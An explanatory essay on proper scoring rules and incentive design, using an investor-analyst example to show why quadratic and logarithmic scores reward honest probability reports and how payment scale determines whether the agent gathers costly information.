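# Paying for accuracy: when a utility-maximising agent works hard and reports honestly

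## What does it mean to pay an agent for accuracy?

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a stated probability and what later happened, and returns a number. Meteorologists grade rain forecasts this way. When pay depends on this number and the formula is well chosen, a person who wants the highest expected payment does best by stating the probability they really believe, and also has a reason to work at forming a better one. Decision theory and game theory provide proofs of both claims, but the proofs depend on conditions that can fail.

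*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) uses the standard example of an investor and an analyst. The investor wants to know whether a project will succeed before deciding whether to invest. The analyst can find out more, but research takes effort, and he cares about his own payment, not about helping her. So she has to design a payment that makes it in his interest to do what she needs.

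### Who moves, and in what order

The investor is the *principal*, the party that asks for an assessment and sets the reward. The analyst is the *agent*, who forms the assessment and reports it. His *belief*, q, is the probability he privately assigns to success. His *report*, r, is the probability he states, and nothing forces r to equal q. The *outcome*, x, is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The scoring rule fixes a payment for every pair of r and x, and play runs as follows:

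1. The investor announces the scoring rule and commits to it.
2. The analyst decides whether to do the research. If he does, he privately sees a *signal*, a piece of information about the project, and revises his belief. Otherwise he keeps the belief he started with.
3. The analyst reports a probability, any probability he likes.
4. The project succeeds or fails, and both of them see which.
5. The investor pays what the rule prescribes.

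The investor commits to the formula in step 1, before the analyst reports, because otherwise he couldn't work out what each report would earn him. We also assume that the project goes ahead with or without the investor's money, so there is always an outcome to base the payment on.

An agent who maximises *expected utility* assigns a number to how good each possible payment would be, weights it by the probability he gives to receiving that payment, and picks the action with the highest total. In the simplest case the agent is *risk neutral*: he values a gamble at its expected payment, so his utility can be measured in money. For a risk-neutral analyst who believes that success has probability q, a report is worth q times the payment after success plus (1 − q) times the payment after failure.

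Suppose that before any research the analyst thinks success and failure equally likely, so his *prior* probability of success is 0.5. Research is equally likely to give a favourable or an unfavourable signal. A favourable signal raises his probability of success to 0.75 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.25. This revised belief is his *posterior*. A test that is right three times in four, whether the project will succeed or fail, produces these figures. The two posteriors must average to the prior of 0.5, because if the analyst could expect in advance that research would raise his belief, he ought to have raised it already.

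An analyst who skips the research and reports the prior of 0.5 is honest, but he doesn't help the investor, who already knew the prior. She wants him to do the research and then report what he believes.

### Paying for closeness

The obvious reward grows as the report gets closer to what happened. Let the investor pay 100(1 − |r − x|), where |r − x| is the distance between report and outcome. After a success the analyst collects 100r, and after a failure 100(1 − r). This looks fair enough, and Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, describe the equivalent penalty for weather forecasters as "apparently reasonable". But take an analyst who has seen the favourable signal and believes 0.75:

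| Report | Payment if the project succeeds | Payment if it fails | Average payment at belief 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.75 (honest) | 75 | 25 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 75 |

The agent earns 62.5 on average if he reports honestly and 75 if he reports 1, so he reports 1. Each percentage point he adds to his report earns him one more unit of money if the project succeeds, which he thinks has a 75% chance of happening, and costs him one unit if it fails. Each added point therefore earns him half a unit on average, so he raises his report all the way to 1.

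In general, the average payment at belief q is 100(1 − q) + 100(2q − 1)r. This is a straight line in r, so whenever it slopes, it is highest at one end. Mitchell and Ferro reach the same result for a forecaster of rain. The best forecast is 1 if the forecaster's belief is above one half and 0 if it is below, and every forecast does equally well if it is exactly one half.

The investor therefore hears only "certain success" or "certain failure", and she cannot tell a belief of 0.51 from a belief of 0.99. This can cost her money. Suppose she must invest 90 to get back 100 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the analyst believes the probability of success is 0.75, the investment loses 15 on average, and an honest report would keep her out. But he reports 1, because that maximises his expected pay under the contract, and she invests.

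Forecasters call this behaviour *hedging*, which is confusing because a hedge in ordinary English is a cautious statement. Mitchell and Ferro use the word for any published forecast that departs from the forecaster's actual judgement to get a better score, so it includes the wild exaggeration in the table.

A scoring rule is *proper* if, whatever the agent believes, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. Economists also call a reward scheme *incentive compatible* when honest reporting is in the agent's own interest. The closeness reward is not proper, because honesty maximises the expected score only when the belief is 0, 0.5 or 1. Squaring the distance fixes this. *Why the Brier Score is a "proper" scoring system* (1986), a note in the library of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration,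 addresses the question "Why square anything?" Squaring turns the straight line of expected scores into a curve that peaks at the honest report.

### Misreporting and idleness

The investor has two problems. She cannot see the analyst's belief, so he may misreport it, which economists call hidden information. She also cannot see whether he did the research, so he may skip it and report a number anyway, which is a problem of hidden effort.

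The investor can't learn much from the result of one project. If the analyst reports a 0.75 chance of success and the project fails, he may still have been right, since one in four such projects should fail. An analyst who does no work can hide it by tossing a coin and reporting 0.75 on heads and 0.25 on tails, which produces the same mix of high and low figures as a diligent colleague's reports. The investor can tell them apart only by comparing many reports with their outcomes. About three quarters of the projects that the diligent analyst puts at 0.75 succeed, compared with about half of those that the coin-tosser puts at 0.75.

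Suppose the investor pays a flat fee of 60 for any report instead of using a formula. The analyst then has no reason to lie and no reason to tell the truth, so the investor is relying on his good nature. As Border points out in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, a constant payment still counts as proper, because the honest report ties for first place. But it is not strictly proper, and the investor needs a strictly proper payment to give the analyst a reason to be honest. The flat fee also leaves the analyst idle, since research would cost him something and add nothing to the 60.

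A payment rule can solve one of these problems without solving the other. The closeness reward gets the analyst to work, but also to exaggerate, because without research every report averages 50, while with research he can report 1 or 0 and average 75. If the investor instead uses a strictly proper rule but pays only pennies, the analyst has reason to report what he believes but not to do the research, so he honestly reports 0.5 on project after project. Liu and Saona show that this holds for proper rules in general. If being informed raises the analyst's pay by less than the research costs him, he will not do the research, however well the rule rewards honesty.

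The investor can change the size of the payments, and honest reporting will still maximise the agent's expected payment. Border notes that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper when the principal multiplies every payment by the same positive number or adds the same amount to all of them. Multiplying by ten makes the expected gain in payment from research ten times as large and leaves the best report unchanged. The principal's budget limits how far she can scale up the payments. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) came to the subject through the problem of getting students to put effort into marking each other's work. Their paper, *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, puts a ceiling on the score because the principal could otherwise make the incentive as large as she liked by scaling up.

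### Weather forecasts and the origin of the idea

The worry about misreporting came out of meteorology. Some forecasters had been attaching rough probabilities to their forecasts since 1905, when W. E. Cooke began doing so in Western Australia. According to Border, an American colleague objected at the time that the public wanted unequivocal forecasts. Probability forecasts also require a standard for judging how good they are.

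In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau described a forecaster who lets the scoring system determine his forecasts by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier thought this was an understandable temptation because it is often easier to analyse how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather. He wrote that a satisfactory scheme should influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". He considered this standard difficult and perhaps impossible to meet in general, but thought it looked possible for probability forecasts.

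His score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), added up over the classes of weather (rain and no rain, say) and averaged over all occasions. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 2 for one who is always certain and always wrong. In ten actual forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who couldn't tell one occasion from another and put the chance of rain at 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, and someone who put it at 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44.

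Brier showed that a forecaster who gives the same forecast on every occasion scores best by giving the actual frequency of rain. For a forecaster whose beliefs change from day to day, he relied more on assertion, remarking that anyone who forecasts only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Border finds the argument hard to follow, and credits the statistician I. J. Good with proving soon afterwards that a logarithmic score is strictly proper.

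Brier's formula has no place for the cost of finding out more. John McCarthy, better known as a computer scientist, brought that in with a short paper of 1956, which McCarthy (1981) summarised in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he states and the weather that follows. The client must first get him to state his real probabilities. But the weatherman can also run experiments, each at a cost to himself, and the client would like him to run exactly those that she would run if she bore his costs and the decision were hers. McCarthy's solution was to sell the weatherman the business and add a fair side bet on the weather at the prior probabilities. Once he owns the business, a better forecast is worth as much to him as it used to be to her. (McCarthy admitted that the paper contained an error in the case of just two possible weathers,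 and that he had never understood exactly what was at issue.)

### The argument as five premises

We will test the claim that the analyst will do the research and then report exactly what he believes. The claim follows from five premises.

1. Both parties see the outcome. The payment depends on x, so somebody has to find out what x was, and the two of them have to agree on it.
2. The scoring rule is strictly proper.
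3. The agent values only the expected payment. He doesn't mind risk, he isn't trying to beat a colleague, and he doesn't care whether the investor invests.
4. The stakes exceed the cost of work. The expected payment with the signal, minus the expected payment without it, is larger than what the research costs.
5. The agent understands the rule, at least well enough to know that honesty pays best.

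Whatever the analyst believes when he reports, premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 make honesty his best choice. He can foresee this when deciding whether to do the research, so he compares what he would earn by reporting honestly with and without it. Premise 4 then leads him to do the research.

These premises are sufficient but not necessary. Plenty of people on a flat fee do careful work and say what they think. McCarthy suspected that society often works better than his theory predicts because people want to do what others expect of them, regardless of the reward. That is a welcome failure of premise 3. When a premise fails, the investor loses a guarantee, and what she gets instead depends on how it fails.

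Premise 5 was in trouble from the start, though it sounds like the safest of the five. A score that rewards honesty is of limited use if forecasters don't believe that it does. When the Weather Bureau tried the new score for several months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts, the score met some criticism at first. Brier attributed most of the criticism to people not understanding the method, or to their disillusionment at finding how seldom anyone could forecast rain with much confidence. He was defending his own invention, so his explanation may be a little generous to it.

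## Why is the honest report the one that pays best?

When the investor paid for closeness, the analyst reported 1 although he believed 0.75. Squaring the distance removes his reason to exaggerate. Suppose the investor instead pays 100[1 − (r − x)²], the *quadratic scoring rule* that Liu and Saona use in their example. This is Brier's score, reversed so that higher is better and rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

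### The proof for the quadratic rule

An analyst who believes q and reports r earns 100[1 − (1 − r)²] with probability q and 100(1 − r²) with probability 1 − q. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives his average payment:

100[1 − q(1 − q)] − 100(r − q)²

The report r appears only in the second term, −100(r − q)². That term is zero when r = q and negative otherwise, so the honest report has a higher expected payment than any other, whatever the analyst believes. This makes the rule strictly proper. The analyst's *expected loss* from misreporting is 100(r − q)².

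If the analyst believes the project has a 0.75 chance of success, the honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 1, the best one under the closeness reward, now earns 100 or 0 and averages 75. A report of 0.5 earns 75 whatever happens, which a risk-averse analyst might prefer to the gamble.

We can also see the result by letting the analyst raise his report a hundredth at a time. From a report of r, one more hundredth adds about 2(1 − r) to his payment after a success and subtracts about 2r after a failure. At 0.6 he stakes 1.2 to win 0.8, which is a good bet if success is more than 60% likely. At 0.8 he stakes 1.6 to win 0.4, which is a good bet only if success is more than 80% likely. An analyst who believes 0.75 therefore accepts every bet up to 0.75 and refuses the next one. Under the closeness reward, every bet was at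 even odds, so he had no reason to stop.

### The logarithmic rule

I. J. Good's logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the analyst gave to what happened, which is r after a success and 1 − r after a failure. Let the investor pay 100 plus 25 times this logarithm, taken to base 2. On this scale the logarithmic and quadratic rules agree that a report of 0.5 earns 75 for certain and that a report of 1 earns 100 if the project succeeds. For an analyst who believes 0.75, the two compare like this:

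| Report | Quadratic: success | Quadratic: failure | Quadratic: average | Logarithmic: success | Logarithmic: failure | Logarithmic: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.75 (honest) | 93.75 | 43.75 | 81.25 | 89.6 | 50 | 79.7 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 19 | 79 | 96.2 | 17.0 | 76.4 |
| 0.99 | 99.99 | 1.99 | 75.49 | 99.6 | −66.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 100 | minus infinity | minus infinity |

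Honesty wins here too. Subtracting the average payment for a report of r from the average payment for the honest report leaves 25 times

q log(q/r) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

This expression is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the report from the belief. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of belief to report over the outcomes, using the belief as weights. The divergence is never negative because the natural logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. (Changing the base only multiplies the divergence by a positive constant.) Flipping the ratios changes the sign of their logarithms, so minus the divergence is at most q(r/q − 1) + (1 − q)((1 − r)/(1 − q) − 1), which is (r − q) + (q − r), or zero. Equality requires both ratios to be 1, so the loss is zero only when the report is honest.

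### Choosing between the two

The bottom rows of the table show the obvious practical difference between the rules. Under the quadratic rule, the analyst never has to pay anything. Under the logarithmic rule, his fine grows without limit as his report approaches a certainty that turns out wrong, and nobody can collect an infinite fine. A report of 0.999 followed by a failure costs him 149. The investor could restrict the reports she accepts, but to keep every payment at zero or above on this scale, she would have to limit them to between 1/16 and 15/16. Analysts who believe 0.95 and 0.99 would then both report 15/16.

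The logarithmic rule's severity is useful, though, to an investor who cares about rare disasters. An analyst who believes 0.99 but reports 0.999 presents a one-in-a-hundred risk as one in a thousand. This costs him less than 0.01 on average under the quadratic rule and about 0.5 under the logarithmic one. The quadratic rule therefore gives the investor almost no help in telling these two beliefs apart.

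The quadratic loss is also symmetric. An agent that reports 0.99 when its belief is 0.9 loses 0.81, and so does one that reports 0.9 when its belief is 0.99. Under the logarithmic rule, the first loses 5.2 and the second 2.6. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reports the statistician Leonard Savage's result that, for two outcomes, only the squared difference or a constant multiple of it gives a symmetric loss.

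The logarithmic and quadratic rules also differ when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose a project can succeed, break even or fail, and two analysts both give success a probability of 0.6. The first splits the remaining 0.4 evenly, and the second puts all of it on breaking even. If the project succeeds, the logarithmic rule gives them equal pay, because pay depends only on the 0.6. The quadratic rule, extended to three outcomes on the same scale, gives 88 to the first analyst and 84 to the second, because it also deducts for the squared probabilities of the outcomes that didn't happen.

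Researchers disagree about whether these other probabilities should count. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician José Bernardo's view that only the probability near the true value should matter, and note that atmospheric scientists have disagreed because they want some credit for a near miss. The quadratic rule doesn't give that credit either. In the example, the analyst who bet on the near miss earned less.

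Anyone who shares Bernardo's view has to use the logarithm when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose pay is a smooth function f of the probability given to what happened. The analyst has a total probability of 1 to spread over the outcomes, and he stops moving it around when a little more would be worth the same to him on every outcome. For him to stop at his honest probabilities, q f′(q) must be equal for every pair of probabilities that can occur together (f′ is the slope of f). With three or more outcomes this forces q f′(q) to be constant, and only a logarithm has that property, apart from rescaling. With two outcomes q f′(q) only has to be the same at q and 1 − q, and the quadratic rule also satisfies this. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* credits this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, and shows that f need not be smooth.

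The logarithmic score can also grow without limit. When the forecast concerns a continuous quantity, the report is a density (probability per unit of the quantity), and a density has no upper limit. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this problem arose at a forecasting challenge in Southampton in April 2005. The quantities to be predicted took only discrete values, so the logarithmic score encouraged entrants to put artificially tall spikes on those values.

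### A convex curve and its tangents

In his letter, McCarthy wrote that getting the weatherman to report his real probabilities "puts a certain requirement on the payoff rule". The requirement is easiest to see in a drawing.

An analyst who reports r is paid S(r, 1) after a success and S(r, 0) after a failure. If he believes that success has probability q, his expected payment is q S(r, 1) + (1 − q) S(r, 0). For a fixed report, the graph of this payment against q is a straight line from height S(r, 0) at q = 0 to height S(r, 1) at q = 1. Each report gives a line, and the analyst wants the report whose line is highest at his own belief.

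Under the quadratic rule, the line for a report of 0.75 rises from 43.75 on the left to 93.75 on the right. An honest analyst with belief q expects to earn G(q) = 100[1 − q(1 − q)], which plots as a shallow bowl, 100 high at both edges and 75 in the middle. The line touches the bowl at 0.75, where both are 81.25 high, and lies below it everywhere else. At a belief of 0.5, for instance, the line is at 68.75 and the bowl at 75, so an analyst with that belief would lose 6.25 in expected earnings by reporting 0.75.

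A function is *convex* if a straight line joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with this bowl. A *supporting line* touches the graph at some point and never rises above it. Where the graph is smooth, the supporting line is the tangent. By a theorem of McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971), a scoring rule is proper exactly when its payments for each report are the heights, at the two ends, of a line that supports the graph of a convex function at that report. The same convex function must be used for every report. The rule is strictly proper exactly when the function is also strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretches.

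With two outcomes, the expected payment for each report is a straight line when plotted against the analyst's belief. Suppose the rule is proper, and let G(q) be his expected payment for reporting honestly at belief q. The line for report q has height G(q) at q, and no other line is higher there, since otherwise he would prefer that report. So G is the upper edge of these lines. Halfway between any two beliefs, each line's height is the average of its heights at the two beliefs, and neither of those exceeds G. G at the midpoint therefore can't exceed the average of G at the two beliefs. The same argument works for any other mixture, so G is convex. The line for report r touches G at r and never rises above it, so it is a supporting line.

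For the other direction, start with any convex G and choose a supporting line at every r. Pay the line's right-hand height after a success and its left-hand height after a failure:

- S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r) G′(r)
- S(r, 0) = G(r) − r G′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the chosen line. An analyst who believes q and reports r expects a payment equal to the height of line r at q, which is at most G(q). If he reports q, he expects G(q), so no other report has a higher expected payment. A different report r can match it only if line r touches G at both q and r, which requires G to be straight between them. If G has no straight segments, the honest report is the only best one.

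The flat fee of 60 fits the theorem as a horizontal line, convex but straight throughout, so every report ties. The closeness reward does not fit. All its lines cross at a height of 50 above a belief of 0.5. Below that belief the line for a report of 0 is the highest, and above it the line for a report of 1, so the line for a report of 0.75 is not the highest at a belief of 0.75. The theorem also works as a recipe, since any bounded strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule. (The same curvature makes research valuable to the analyst.)

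*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that McCarthy's version covered a finite list of outcomes. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis to extend it to forecasts given as densities. Savage called his own formula "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous version in a report later published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* (2007). Their general theorem covers any kind of outcome. The belief is then a whole probability distribution instead of a point on an axis, but the argument about supporting lines still applies.

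Adjusting a proper score can take the payments off the supporting lines, even when the adjustment looks harmless. Meteorologists often quote a *skill score*, which is the forecaster's improvement over some reference forecast, divided by the improvement a perfect forecaster would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

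Suppose one in five such projects has succeeded, so the investor uses 0.2 as her reference, and she pays for skill on a single project. A perfect forecaster would beat the reference by 64 points after a success and by only 4 after a failure. Dividing by these numbers makes a point of quadratic score worth sixteen times as much after a failure as after a success. An analyst who believes 0.75 then maximises expected pay by reporting about 0.16. The incentive to misreport shrinks when the investor averages over many forecasts before dividing. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, with Brier's score, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate.

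### How much a small lie costs

Strict properness guarantees that the honest report has the highest expected score, but the margin can be small. Under the quadratic rule, misreporting a belief by 0.1 lowers the expected score by 100 × 0.1², or 1 point out of 100, and misreporting it by 0.05 lowers it by a quarter of a point. An analyst who believes 0.75 and reports 0.85 expects 80.25 instead of 81.25, so he will exaggerate if sounding that optimistic is worth more than 1 point to him for other reasons. He also has little reason to work out whether his belief is 0.75 or 0.77.

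The investor could pick a steeper curve, and Mark Schervish's representation of proper rules, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, shows what she can vary. It describes a proper rule as a collection of small bets, like the hundredth-by-hundredth bets above, with one at each threshold between 0 and 1. Rules differ in how much weight they place on each threshold. For a smooth curve, the weight is G″, the rate at which the slope of G increases. A small error e near a belief q loses the agent about half the weight at q times e². The quadratic rule has a weight of 200 everywhere, which gives the 1 point lost for an error of 0.1. The logarithmic rule's weight is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), so it is largest near 0 and 1, where the fines were most severe.

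The slope of a line is the payment after a success minus the payment after a failure, so with payments between 0 and 100 it must lie between −100 and 100. The investor therefore has at most 200 of weight to distribute, and the quadratic rule spreads all of it evenly. Our investor, who pays 90 for the chance of getting 100 back, mostly cares which side of 0.9 the belief is on. She can make misreporting near 0.9 cost the agent more, but only by making it cost less somewhere else.

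### Which assessments a score can draw out

If the investor puts all the weight at 0.5, the curve becomes a V, and the rule pays 100 if the outcome the analyst called more likely happens and nothing otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery discuss this as the zero-one score. It is proper, but it gives the analyst no reason to reveal how likely he thinks an outcome is, only which one he thinks more likely. The same is true whenever someone is paid for a correct guess, however many answers are possible.

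The choice of score matters even more when the investor asks for a quantity. Suppose she asks what the project will earn, and the analyst believes it has a 45% chance of earning nothing, a 35% chance of earning 100 and a 20% chance of earning 500. If she pays for a correct guess, his best answer is 0, the most likely value. If she deducts the squared error from his pay, the expected deduction is the variance of the earnings plus the squared distance between his report and their mean, so he reports the mean, 135. If she deducts the plain distance, he gains by raising his report as long as the truth is more likely to lie above it than below, so he reports the median, 100. All three answers are honest and follow from the same beliefs, so the investor needs to decide whether she wants the most likely value, the mean or the median before she picks the score.

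*Quantiles* work like the median, except that the penalties are unequal. If she charges him 9 for each unit his report is too low and 1 for each unit it is too high, his best report is the figure he thinks the earnings have a 90% chance of not exceeding.

The closeness reward used plain distance, so the analyst maximised the expected reward by reporting the median. The median of an outcome that is 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise is 1, so the analyst reported 1, but the investor wanted the probability. The quadratic rule works for probabilities because the mean maximises the expected reward under it, and the mean of x is the probability of success.

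A property of a distribution is *elicitable* if some score makes its true value the agent's best report. Li and colleagues credit Nicolas Lambert with characterising the statistics that have a proper scoring rule. *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* (2014) attributes the related notion of identifiability to Kent Osband. A property is identifiable if some quantity computed from the report and the outcome averages zero only when the report is right. For the mean, that quantity is the outcome minus the report.

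A simple test rules some properties out. Suppose two different beliefs share the same value of the property, so the same report is best under both. The expected score under a mixture of the two beliefs is a weighted average of the expected scores under each, so that report must also be best under the mixture. The mixture must therefore have the same value of the property. The variance fails this test. An analyst who is sure that the project will earn nothing assigns a variance of 0, and so does one who is sure that it will earn 100. An analyst who thinks the two equally likely assigns a variance of 2,500. No score based on a single outcome can draw out the variance alone. (Passing the test isn't always enough. The likeliest value of a continuous quantity passes, and still no score elicits it.)

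The investor can still get the variance by eliciting the mean of the earnings and the mean of their square, then computing it from the two. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) describes another approach, which grew out of a proposal by Frongillo and colleagues to flip a coin twice instead of once. Half the squared difference between two independent observations equals the variance on average, so a score that compares the report with this number elicits the variance. But the analyst's project runs only once, so the investor would have to use the two means.

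She can instead ask for the whole distribution. The *continuous ranked probability score* applies Brier's squared penalty to every statement of the form "the earnings will be at most y" and adds up the penalties over all y. If the forecaster names a single figure with certainty, the score is the distance between that figure and the actual earnings. Gneiting and Raftery describe an improper score that statisticians have used to choose between models, which adds the squared error of the forecast's mean to the variance that the forecast states. A forecaster minimises this penalty by stating zero variance, which in our example means telling the investor that the project will earn exactly 135.

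### Honest and badly informed

The theorem compares different reports by an agent whose belief is fixed, so it doesn't guarantee that the belief is accurate. Suppose the analyst has misread his data and believes 0.75 when only 40% of such projects succeed. He still reports 0.75, because he expects it to earn him 81.25. The rule penalises his mistake only after he has reported. Over many projects he will earn an average of 63.75 per project, while a report of 0.4 would have earned him 76.

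An honest belief can also be accurate and nearly useless. Gneiting and Raftery distinguish *calibration*, how well stated probabilities match what happens, from *sharpness*, how concentrated the forecasts are. If half the projects succeed, the idle analyst who always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts have no sharpness. He still earns 75 per forecast under the quadratic rule.

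## Why would the agent work to become more accurate?

Under the quadratic rule, an analyst who skips the research and honestly reports 0.5 earns 75 for certain. If he does the research, his belief will be either 0.75 or 0.25, and an honest report of either earns 81.25 on average. Research therefore raises his expected payment by 6.25, before subtracting the cost of the work. This gain is his *acquisition incentive*. A risk-neutral analyst does the research if it costs him less than 6.25 and skips it if it costs more.

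The agent can't get the gain by tossing a coin to choose between reporting 0.75 and 0.25. His belief would still be 0.5, so either report would lower his expected payment by 6.25.

### Why information raises the expected score

Research raises the agent's expected payment because G, which gives an honest agent's expected payment at each belief, is bowl-shaped. Without research, the analyst expects a payment of G(p), where p is his prior. With research, he will hold one of several posteriors, so he expects the average of G over them, weighted by their probabilities.

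The line that supports G at p touches G there and never rises above it. Because the line is straight and the posteriors average to p, its average height over the posteriors is its height at p, which is G(p). The average of G over the posteriors is therefore at least G(p), so information cannot lower the expected score. If the rule is strictly proper, the line touches G only at p, so any signal that sometimes moves the belief raises the expected score.

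Even without the geometry, we can see that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, because he can always ignore it and submit his old report. He may still regret using it on a particular occasion. The analyst's research points to the wrong outcome a quarter of the time, and he then earns 43.75 instead of the 75 his old report would have earned.

A scoring rule that is not strictly proper may give the analyst no reason to do research. The zero-one rule, for example, pays him 100 if the outcome he called more likely happens. Suppose his prior probability of success is 0.9. The same test, which is right three times in four, would either raise it to about 0.96 or lower it to 0.75. He would call success more likely either way, so the research would not raise his expected payment.

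In the statistician David Blackwell's general method for comparing sources of information, one signal is at least as informative as another if someone could produce the second by adding noise to the first. By Blackwell's theorem, this holds exactly when the first signal is at least as valuable to every decision maker, whatever the decision. An agent choosing a report under a proper rule is one such decision maker. Suppose an assistant copies down the analyst's test results and gets a fifth of them backwards. The copied result is right 65% of the time, and the gain from having it falls from 6.25 to 2.25. Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked, though, and then the scoring rule determines which is worth more to the agent. Compare the copied result with a test that exposes one project in ten as a certain failure and otherwise raises the belief to 5/9. This test is worth more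 than the copied result under the quadratic rule (about 2.8 against 2.25) but less under the zero-one rule (10 against 15).

### How much has to be at stake

The *payment scale*, A, is the number that multiplies the score. So far it has been 100. Under the quadratic rule, G(q) = A(1 − q + q²). The constant term and the q term have the same average with or without research, so the gain from research is A times the average of q² minus p². This equals A times the variance of the posterior, an identity that Li and colleagues also use in one of their proofs.

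In the example, the posterior always lands 0.25 away from the prior, so its variance is 0.0625. If research costs c, the investor needs A × 0.0625 to be at least c, which means a scale of at least 16c. (At exactly 16c the analyst is indifferent.) Better tests need smaller stakes for the same cost:

| How often the test is right | Posteriors from a prior of 0.5 | Variance of the posterior | Gain at a scale of 100 | Scale needed for a cost of c |
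|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.01 | 1 | 100c |
| 75% | 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.0625 | 6.25 | 16c |
| 90% | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.16 | 16 | 6.25c |
| Always | 1 or 0 | 0.25 | 25 | 4c |

An agent on a quadratic rule has little reason to check what he is already fairly sure of. If the analyst's prior is 0.9, the 75% test gains him only 0.96 at a scale of 100, because it seldom moves his belief far. The investor would need a scale of about 104c to get him to run it.

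If the investor checks only some of the outcomes and pays a flat amount for the rest, the gain shrinks in proportion. Li and colleagues make the same point about teachers who spot-check their students' marking. Checking half the projects halves the gain to 3.125, so the investor has to double the scale to restore it.

A scale that is too small buys honest ignorance, and a ceiling on pay can force the investor to use one. Suppose the research costs 10 and the investor can't pay more than 100 or less than 0. The quadratic rule would need a scale of 160, so under that rule she can't get the research done at all, even if it would be worth far more than 10 to her. (A rule with a different curve gets more effort out of the same ceiling.)

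### What a bonus does

Suppose the investor adds 20 to every payment. The analyst now expects 95 without research and 101.25 with it, so the difference is still 6.25. Tsakas (2020), in *Robust scoring rules*, makes the same point about the quadratic rule. Adding a constant doesn't change the rule's curvature, and only curvature gives the agent a reason to learn. A fixed bonus can persuade the analyst to take the job, but it doesn't affect whether he does the research once he has taken it.

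The constant can also be negative. If the investor subtracts 75 from every payment, an idle analyst expects to be paid nothing and a diligent one expects to be paid 6.25. If the investor knows the analyst's cost of effort, she can choose the scale to make him work and then choose the constant so that he just breaks even.

In *Mechanism Design for the Truthful Elicitation of Costly Probabilistic Estimates*, Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues give the formulas for an agent who can choose how hard to work. The agent estimates a quantity, and his effort sets the *precision* of the estimate, which is one divided by its variance. To get the precision she wants, the principal sets the scale to the marginal cost of precision divided by the marginal gain in expected score, both measured at that precision. Working beyond that point is then not worth the agent's while.

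Under the logarithmic rule with natural logarithms, one more unit of precision adds about 1/(2θ) to the expected score when precision is already θ. Suppose each unit costs the agent 1 and the principal wants a precision of 4. If she multiplies the score by 8 to set his pay, the next unit adds about 4/θ to his expected pay, which is more than it costs him until θ reaches 4. This works only if each added unit of precision raises the expected score by less than the one before. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to some strictly proper rules that lack this property, and under those rules, setting the scale this way fails to produce the requested precision.

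Precision is a natural unit of effort because n independent observations of equal quality give n times the precision of one. Tsakas cites 2002 work by Robert Clemen, who treated scoring rules as incentive contracts for experts. In Clemen's setting, the expert chooses the sample size, so the contract has to make extra observations worth their cost.

### Selling the project to the analyst

The scale of reward that gets the analyst to do the research is not necessarily the scale the investor should want. In the earlier example, she had to pay 90 for the chance of getting 100 back. At that price she would not invest whether the research put the probability at 0.75 or 0.25, so the research is worthless to her, although the quadratic rule would still reward the analyst for doing it.

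Suppose the price of the investment is 60 instead. At the prior of 0.5 she does not invest. After a favourable signal she invests and expects to gain 15. Favourable signals come half the time, so the research is worth 7.5 to her. She could sell the analyst the right to invest, which is McCarthy's idea of selling the business to the weatherman. The analyst then gains the 7.5 himself, so he does the research whenever it costs less than that, which is exactly when it is worth doing.

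Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, put the problem in terms of total cost. A planner wants a forecast of the mean of an uncertain quantity. The agent can improve the forecast at a constant cost per unit of precision, but the planner can verify neither his cost nor the precision he achieves. She wants to minimise the expected losses from planning on a poor forecast plus what she pays the agent. More accuracy is therefore good only up to a point. (Li and colleagues report that Osband also restricted the form of the scoring rule, and that the quadratic rule was the best one within those restrictions.)

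*Optimal Incentive Contracts for Experts* (Köhler, 2004) explains that selling the project to the agent is the best contract in Osband's model because the agent has enough money to cover any loss. If the planner knows the agent's costs, she sells him the whole project. If she doesn't, she sells him only a fraction, which limits how much an agent with low costs can gain by pretending to have high costs and buying the project too cheaply.

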